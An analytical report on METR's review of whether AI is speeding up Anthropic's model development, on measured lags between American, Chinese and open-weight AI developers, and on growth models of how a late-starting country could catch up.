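METR made the most thorough attempt to get beyond self-reports, examining Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It published its findings on 5 November.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access to their models and credit to run them.

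METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and Rodriguez says almost every version still showed progress at about twice the earlier rate.

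METR's overall judgment is more cautious. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, METR says Anthropic is "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR estimates that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from the use of AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose only that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations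 were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means readers must take the 80% figure largely on trust. The figure is somewhat more credible because METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration.

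The investigation also showed how much a company's public summary can leave out. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

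The difference mattered because Anthropic had chosen a doubling of its research pace as an early warning threshold, and planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

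The 1.9 figure is a ratio of two slopes, so it doesn't give a doubling time in days. If each doubling of the time horizon takes the same number of index points, the new doubling time is the old one divided by 1.9. An old doubling time of 190 days would become 100 days, or 127 or 68 days at the ends of METR's interval.

The 80% estimate can be used to roughly calculate Anthropic's pace without AI. The speed-up raised the pace from 1 to 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72, the pace without it would be about 1.18 times the old one. The doubling time in the example would then have fallen from 190 days to about 160 instead of 100.

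If METR is right, the doubling time at Anthropic has changed since early 2024 and may change again. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. If progress speeds up as models become more capable, that would favour whoever has the strongest internal models.

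### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doubts that any of them could have sustained it for a year. The timing is weak evidence for AI assistance. The speed-up began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The case for AI assistance therefore depends on what kept the pace high afterwards.

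The most detailed rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately. The industry-wide speed-up of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, and the change is visible from public models alone. If AI assistance had added a second speed-up to the first, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original pace, but it isn't. Nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

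This weakens METR's argument about persistence. OpenAI's steeper trend also lasted well after 2024, and it began when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Industry-wide trends fit the catching-up explanation too. Epoch's line for reasoning models rises at about 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. If the whole frontier had doubled its pace again in October 2025, models released after that should have risen well above a single line.

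METR acknowledges that the speed-up looks smaller when it compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies. It thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. The public trends also leave out Anthropic's newest internal models, and including those models raised METR's estimate.

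Future results should help separate the two explanations. If Anthropic's scores keep rising at the new rate while it is ahead, catching up will become a much less plausible cause. If their growth slows to the pace of its competitors, nostalgebraist was probably right.

The speed-up would also look too large if the earlier period was unusually slow, a possibility METR raises. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than its measured pace before October 2025, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

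A single jump can have a similar effect. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4, which is below the 95% interval for the index but within METR's wider range. The narrower interval can't cover every reasonable choice of curve, so it makes the result look more certain than it is. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the test scores are just the part readers can see. He may well be right, but outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to settle the argument.

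The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a third explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. METR ruled out training compute, but companies also spend money on experiments, data, staff and running AI agents, so the two findings may partly describe the same thing. If Anthropic pays for thousands of hours of work by its own models, an economist could count that as higher spending and METR could count it as AI assistance.

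For a country planning a late start, a speed-up that came from unreleased models would be much harder to copy than one that came from spending on experiments and data. More spending would mainly raise the price of competing, because any well-funded project could buy more of both, but outsiders can't buy access to unreleased models.

The index may also overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, so messier research may not have sped up as much. It may also miss gains. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

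## Measured gaps between leading and following developers

So far there is no clear sign that following developers are falling further behind, as they should be if AI assistance is speeding up the leaders. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American ones, which is no worse than in earlier years. However, the estimated gap depends heavily on which tests are used. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was two months behind on its developer's tests but eight months behind on a government laboratory's.

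### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In data Epoch AI published around then, it scored 144.6 on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level on 16 April, with 146.8, so the lag was 229 days, or seven and a half months.

Leading models rarely match a follower's score exactly, so the starting date is partly a matter of choice. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released three weeks before o3, came within 0.6 points of DeepSeek's score, and counting from its release gives a lag of 251 days. Uncertainty in the score affects the lag more. DeepSeek-V3.2's interval runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The lag is almost a year at the low end, which OpenAI's o1 was the first leading model to match, and only five or six months at the high end.

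A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3. This was 100 days after o3 and four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro had come close to that score. Over the next few months, the leading Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, scored between 144.6 and 145.3, so by December the Chinese lag had roughly doubled. Headlines tend to appear on the day a follower releases a model, when its lag is shortest.

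This backward-looking lag differs from the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates both. In July 2026 the best Chinese model was about five months behind on the ECI, but the Chinese trend would not reach the estimated score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after that model's release. The second figure is less certain because it depends on an extrapolated trend and an unofficial score, but it is more relevant to a country deciding whether to start trying to catch up.

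### The measured lags

Epoch AI tracks Chinese and American models over time, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) does the same for open-weight and closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese developer. For cybersecurity, NDTV reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch's figure for autumn 2026.

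| Follower | Measure | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | ECI | To October 2025 | 3 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
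| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | UK AISI's cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | NDTV |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Epoch's cyber index | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Open-weight models are estimated to be three or four months behind and Chinese models seven, even though most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. This is partly because the Chinese average includes the early years, when the gap was widest. The two analyses may also choose the matching date differently.

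A four-month lag is about as large as the gap among the leading models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the ten strongest models, from several companies, were within 0.2 units of one another on the capability scale. That is a little over four months at the paper's rate of progress.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, it was six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026, and one technology executive told NDTV that the gap would soon disappear. But the average lag of open-weight models on the ECI rose from three months to four, and Barry's figure for the autumn is at the top of UK AISI's range. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty in a single model's lag.

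### Why the answer depends on the tests

Training on material that resembles a public test can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's suite, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite beforehand, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

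The difference came largely from a few tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The GPQA Diamond scores are so high that the models could differ greatly in ability and still score about the same, even if nobody had tuned them for the test.

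Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern across several models. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers may be unintentionally tuning their models to the public tests. American developers tune their models too. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Tuning therefore shortens the measured lag only to the extent that followers do it more than leaders.

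Some reports of a vanishing gap compare benchmark scores rather than time. In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison of scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. A 3% difference in score could represent a few weeks of progress or many months, depending on how quickly the leaders were improving near that level. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores from a different index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, a gap of 28%.

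Unreleased models can make the true lag longer than the gap between public releases. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. If a follower published its own models immediately, counting from the date Anthropic's staff got access would add six weeks to its lag. scaling01 suspects that American developers were also holding back larger models in July. Followers may have unreleased models as well. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that Chinese developers could well have very good ones, but he offered no evidence.

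### The disputes over GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, while the US government was restricting access to Claude Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released to the public. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called the Chinese model "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic" (Geo News, *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). His comparison excluded Fable 5, which was unavailable because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone.

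Sacks was too generous even against the models that remained. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI judged it similar to the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, caused a larger argument. Moonshot claimed that the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces), and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the race had been reset. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's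 *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

On broader tests, K3 was further behind. scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published results for tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity. Even on this selection, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12. On FrontierMath, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. From these and other results, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and coding, the same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

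The government tests showed an even clearer gap in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks in which models try to exploit flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 did so on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. The assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

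In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably about six. That estimate seems fair. K3 had caught up in front-end coding, where its results were easiest to see, but not in mathematics or cybersecurity.

By late November the discussion had turned to whether the gap would widen. Tom's Hardware cited Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and suggested that the gap could grow to nine months as the US tightened its chip rules and American companies protected their models better. The nine-month figure is a forecast. The article also treats Barry's figure of six to seven months as a measure of general ability, although it covers only cybersecurity.

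### From months to capability ratios

A lag of d days corresponds to a task-length ratio of 2^(d/T), where T is the doubling time of the time horizon. The table uses two values of T, the hundred-day figure and METR's long-run figure of 196 days.

| Lag | Ratio if the horizon doubles every 100 days | Ratio if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.3 | 1.5 |
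| 7 months | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 9 months | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 14 months | 19 | 4.5 |

With a four-month lag and a hundred-day doubling time, the follower's best model can do three-hour tasks when the leader's can do seven-hour ones.

Mowshowitz writes of Kimi K3 that the lag is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". In the table, the ratio was 2.1 for a follower seven months behind when the horizon doubled every 196 days. If that follower has since cut its lag to four months but the doubling time has fallen to 100 days, the ratio is now 2.3, which puts it slightly further behind in task length.

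The gap in ECI scores suggests a larger ratio between the time horizons of leading and open-weight models than the four-month lag does. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points between January and May 2026. At 5 points per doubling, the leaders' time horizon would be about 3 times as long, and at the 3.75 points that newer models suggest, it would be about 4.4 times as long. The frontier normally rises by about 5 points in four months, so the leaders had probably just made an unusually large jump. A lag measures only how long ago the leader passed the follower's current score, so it doesn't reflect how far the leader has advanced since.

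The ratio also depends on what one measures. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of success on a typical task. Converting V4 Pro's eight-month lag at a hundred-day doubling time gives a ratio of only 5.4, because that ratio compares task lengths rather than odds.

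### Why followers have kept pace

A follower knows in advance that its goal is achievable. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and an account of its training, which gave every other follower a starting point.

Staff who change employers also take methods with them, but this probably explains little of China's pace. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research finding that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and have less computing power for experiments. But a few returning researchers, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, can matter a great deal.

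Followers can also train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. scaling01 found that Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American models' scores since around August to October 2025, but did not consider this good evidence of when large-scale distillation began.

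The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. This is plausible because public versions of American models block many requests for exploits, which leaves few outputs to learn from.

Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, their lag should now grow. But the US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips at about the same time, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it is short of them. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

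### The falling cost of an old level

Followers also benefit because reaching a given level of capability takes less computation each year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many, 4.0 × 10^24, to train R1, which scored 139.3 less than two years later.

The general rate of decline comes from tracking the least training computation any model has used so far to reach each score. For models from 2023 to 2025, using scores from Artificial Analysis, the median decline across score levels was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, so the computation needed halved about every three months by the lower figure and every two months by the higher. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was about threefold per year, but it left out improvements in the later stages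 of training.

Excluding Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 from the analysis lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Critics had objected that the high figures depended on a few inefficient models. These two used enormous amounts of computation for what they could do, so later models could match them with far less computation and no great advance in method. The rerun mostly resolves this objection, and the critic who had named the two models withdrew the claim that they drove the result.

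The estimates remain very rough. The yearly fall ranged from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, depending on the score level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a median of about tenfold from a similar calculation but describes the method as unreliable. Newer models may also be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models need less training partly because they do more computation each time someone uses them. A threefold fall now looks too low, but the data can't distinguish well between tenfold and 60-fold.

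A developer with a tenth of the leader's training computation could match the leader's current model in about ten months if the computation needed falls 16-fold a year, in just under seven months if it falls 60-fold, and in more than two years if it falls only threefold. Measured lags fit the two faster rates better. These estimates exclude the cost of failed experiments, staff and data, and where a follower has distilled a leader's model, the leader has already paid for some of the work.

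### What following has taken

Epoch's scores and computation estimates allow a comparison of three developers that were behind in early 2025. Each lag is given as a range. The shorter lag is measured from the first leading model that scored above the follower's model, and the longer lag is measured from the last leading model that scored below it.

| Model | Date | Training computation | ECI | Lag |
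|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 | 1–4 months |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 | 2–5 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Unknown | 134.9 | 8–11 months |

The dates of the leading models come from a later edition of Epoch AI's scores, which can differ from the earlier edition's by a few tenths of a point.

xAI used nearly 90 times as much computation as DeepSeek for about the same score. Part of the difference is that R1 reasons at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. DeepSeek also managed with few people, since by Qian's figures it had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

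But xAI's spending did get it to the frontier. The company started in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.4, slightly above o3. Epoch tentatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI's record is the best evidence that a late starter can reach the frontier in about two years if it can buy computing power on the leaders' scale and put it to use quickly.

The French company Mistral also started in 2023, and of these cases its position is closest to a middle power's. After two years it was eight to eleven months behind, though its score is so uncertain that the lag could have been over two years.

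Z.ai took longer than either. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it released its first large language model in 2021. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, and in June 2026 its model GLM-5.2 was about six months behind on CAISI's tests. Z.ai has not disclosed the model's development cost, so its revenue is at best a rough guide to how little money a follower needs.

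## Growth models: what a doubling time implies for a late starter

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed about four to eight months behind the leaders, even though the doubling time of the frontier's time horizon has fallen from about seven months to three or four. The algebra below shows how this is possible. T is again the frontier's doubling time and L is the follower's lag, both in days.

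### Fixed targets, steady lags and catching up

Suppose a group of countries sets out to match today's best model and delivers after D days. If the frontier's horizon doubles every T days, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(D/T) by then. Over three years (1,095 days), a doubling time of 100 days gives 10.95 doublings and a gap of about 2,000-fold, while a doubling time of 196 days gives 5.6 doublings and a 48-fold gap. A project that aimed at one-hour tasks would be three years behind in both cases, but its rivals' models could do 48-hour tasks in the slower case and tasks of about a working year in the faster one.

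A follower that already has a model and improves at the leader's rate is in a different position. If the leader's horizon today is H, then after t days

leader = H × 2^(t/T), follower = H × 2^((t − L)/T)

A follower with a 200-day lag always has the task horizon the leader had 200 days earlier, whether the doubling time is 196 days or 100. But each extra day of delay shortens the follower's horizon by 0.35% with the longer doubling time and 0.7% with the shorter one.

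When the pace changes, a follower that repeats the leader's steps after a fixed delay stays the same number of days behind. A follower that speeds up on the same day as the leader, perhaps because both buy the same new chips, keeps the same ratio between its capability and the leader's, so its lag in days eventually shrinks. For example, a gap of about 1.5 doublings is a lag of 300 days when capability doubles every 196 days, but 153 days when it doubles every 100 days.

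To draw level, the follower needs a shorter doubling time than the leader's. Call it F. The initial gap is L/T doublings, and it shrinks by 1/F − 1/T doublings a day, so

days to draw level = (L/T) / (1/F − 1/T) = L × F / (T − F)

If the follower starts 300 days behind (L = 300) and doubles every 75 days (F = 75) while the leader doubles every 100 (T = 100), the follower catches up in 900 days. The leader completes nine doublings in that time and the follower 12, which makes up the initial gap of three. For a given lag, only the ratio of F to T matters, so catching up also takes 900 days if the leader doubles every 196 days and the follower every 147.

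| Follower's doubling time when T = 100 | Days to make up a 300-day lag |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 2,700 |
| 75 days | 900 |
| 50 days | 300 |

A follower with a doubling time of 75 days would grow 29-fold a year, compared with 12.5-fold for the leader. It would have to sustain that rate for two and a half years.

### Revising the target

The 2,000-fold gap assumes that the project's target stays fixed for three years. If the project can keep raising its target to the current frontier until R days before delivery, and can still meet it, the gap falls to 2^(R/T), where T is the doubling time in days. With R = 180, the gap is 3.5-fold at T = 100 and 1.9-fold at T = 196.

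A project can change its training methods and data fairly late, but its budget, power supply and chip order are much harder to change. The disadvantage of a rigid plan therefore depends on how much of the frontier's growth comes from computation rather than better methods.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to separate the two. They relate a model's horizon to its training computation, C, and its algorithmic efficiency, A:

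log(horizon) = constant + 0.45 × (log A + log C)

Multiplying either A or C by ten makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The researchers estimated the exponent of 0.45 from two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. The relationship held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of computation, though it flattened somewhat at the top. Combining it with METR's long-run trend, they estimated that efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, with a very wide interval of about twofold to 37-fold.

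Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used this result to calculate that about 46% of the horizon's growth comes from algorithmic progress and the rest from computation. In natural logarithms, algorithmic efficiency grows by 1.27 a year and training computation, which rises about 4.5-fold a year, grows by 1.50, so efficiency contributes 46% of the total. The uncertainty in efficiency gives a range of 31% to 71% for the algorithmic share, and a separate calculation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 52%. These figures describe the trend up to 2025, so the split may differ at the faster pace of 2026.

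If the 46% holds, a project that fixes only one of the two inputs loses much less than one that fixes both:

| What the project leaves unchanged for three years | Gap at T = 196 | Gap at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and methods | 48-fold | 2,000-fold |
| Computation only | 8-fold | 60-fold |
| Methods only | 6-fold | 33-fold |

### What a shortage of chips costs

In the same model, a follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader if its computation remains a constant fraction of the leader's. With a tenth of the leader's computation and equally good methods, it would be about ten months behind. If its computation stops growing, the lag lengthens by about 200 days a year, even with the latest methods. If its computation doubles every year while the leader's grows 4.5-fold, the lag lengthens by about 107 days a year. A joint project therefore has to keep adding chips after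 its first data centre opens to avoid falling further behind.

The 46% may also overstate what a follower with few chips can gain from better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress comes from computation, because researchers need computation to run experiments. In their model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the horizon. A follower can avoid this slowdown only by using methods that others have already tested.

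New methods may also work best on large computers. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help developers of any size contributed the remaining factor of 2.6.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately extreme model in which capability equals computation multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computation. If a follower's computation is 10, raising its efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles its capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency again, from 10 to 20, adds nothing, though it would double the capability of a leader with computation of 20. Reality is probably less extreme, but a country can't assume that the leaders' best ideas will work as well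 with much less computation.

### Is copying cheaper than discovery?

A follower usually needs to benefit from the leader's work to improve faster than the leader. For example, it might run fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computation for final training runs. A follower that knew exactly what to do could in principle skip most of the other 90%. But Chinese companies seem to divide their computation in similar proportions, which suggests that followers need many experiments of their own.

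The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that learns from the leader and also does its own research:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the capability gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan sets δ at 10.6%, with learning providing 81% of the follower's initial progress. He did not measure these values but chose them to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the six-month lag because there is less to learn as the gap closes.

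The same effect undermines the 900-day calculation. If the leader moves at a constant speed v, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, and the follower can't overtake unless its own research is faster than the leader's progress. The follower in that calculation starts 300 days behind and initially doubles every 75 days. With Gan's δ and the gap measured in doublings, its own research would double its horizon only about every 350 days, and the rest of its speed comes from learning. The gap then shrinks from three doublings to about two, and the lag levels off at around 205 days, so the follower is still well behind after 900 days.

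Dividing the final gap by the leader's speed gives the follower's long-run lag:

lag = (1 − a/v) / δ

In this model, a follower that does no research of its own ends up 1/δ behind the leader, however fast the leader moves. With Gan's value of δ, that lag is 9.4 months. If leaders kept their methods secret enough to halve δ, it would double to almost 19 months. Secrecy would therefore set a follower back more directly than a hundred-day doubling time would.

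The evidence that developers catch up by learning from rivals is mixed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that developers improve most in the capabilities where they lag. But after accounting for how weak a developer's previous model was, it finds no evidence that a stronger rival leads to a larger improvement. Diminishing returns could explain the larger gains where developers lag without any copying, since early gains in a neglected skill may be easier. However, the analysis controls for changes that affect all developers in the same quarter, so it could miss the effect of a general method, such as training models to reason, that spreads to everyone at once.

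### Relative position or a useful threshold

How much a lag matters depends on why a country wants the model. A country that fears a rival's cyberattacks has to care about the ratio between its capabilities and the rival's, and for a given lag, a shorter doubling time makes that ratio worse. A tax office that wants help reading case files only needs a model good enough for the job.

In the second case, a fast trend helps the follower. Suppose the leader's horizon is four hours and a useful system needs 32. The leader reaches that in 300 days at T = 100, or 588 days at T = 196. A follower 200 days behind reaches it on day 500 or day 788, so the faster trend gives it a useful system more than nine months sooner.

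Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that, for most economic uses, replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one adds little compared with reorganising work, obtaining data and overcoming resistance. Their example is a tax authority looking for fraud, which must justify each adverse decision legally and defend it on appeal, whatever model it uses. They also point out that the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records from 2009, and that more than a decade later doctors still spent about half their day on those records. Their argument is convincing for ordinary administration but weaker for research or coding, where a better model can take over jobs that the old one couldn't do.

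Commercial competition falls between these cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers competing for a prize, with each month of head start raising the odds of winning. In the baseline setting, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so the later of two developers would still win almost 30% of the time. But Gan chose that setting to reproduce an assumed level of research spending. If a head start counted for much more, the second developer would get almost nothing.

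### When AI speeds up its own research

So far the doubling time has been constant. If better models also speed up research, T shrinks as the horizon grows, and a steady lag can become a widening one. Suppose the leader's next doubling takes 100 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The follower starts 200 days behind. After 600 days, the result depends on who benefits from the speed-up:

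| Who speeds up | Lag on day 600 | Leader's horizon divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 days | 4 |
| Both, the follower 200 days later | 200 days | 14 |
| Only the leader | 256 days | 26 |

When both speed up, the follower repeats the leader's path, so its lag stays the same while the ratio more than triples. When only the leader speeds up, the lag grows too, but only after the first 200 days, because until then the follower is still passing through levels that the leader reached at the old pace. This is one reason recent lags are not very reassuring. If AI assistance began speeding up the leaders in late 2025, followers' lags would have shown no effect until well into 2026.

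Both of Gan's papers use a more dramatic scenario, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends 18 months later, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. By his equations, a constant six-month lag equals a tenth of the scenario's total progress at month six, a fifth at month 12 and seven tenths at month 18. These figures show how a lag behaves during rapid acceleration, but they don't forecast when such an acceleration will happen.

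Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep speeding up without any growth in chips or staff. Each improvement has to raise research effort enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort has roughly doubled efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) raises a model's ECI by about 6.5 points. Progress would therefore keep speeding up on its own if each ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

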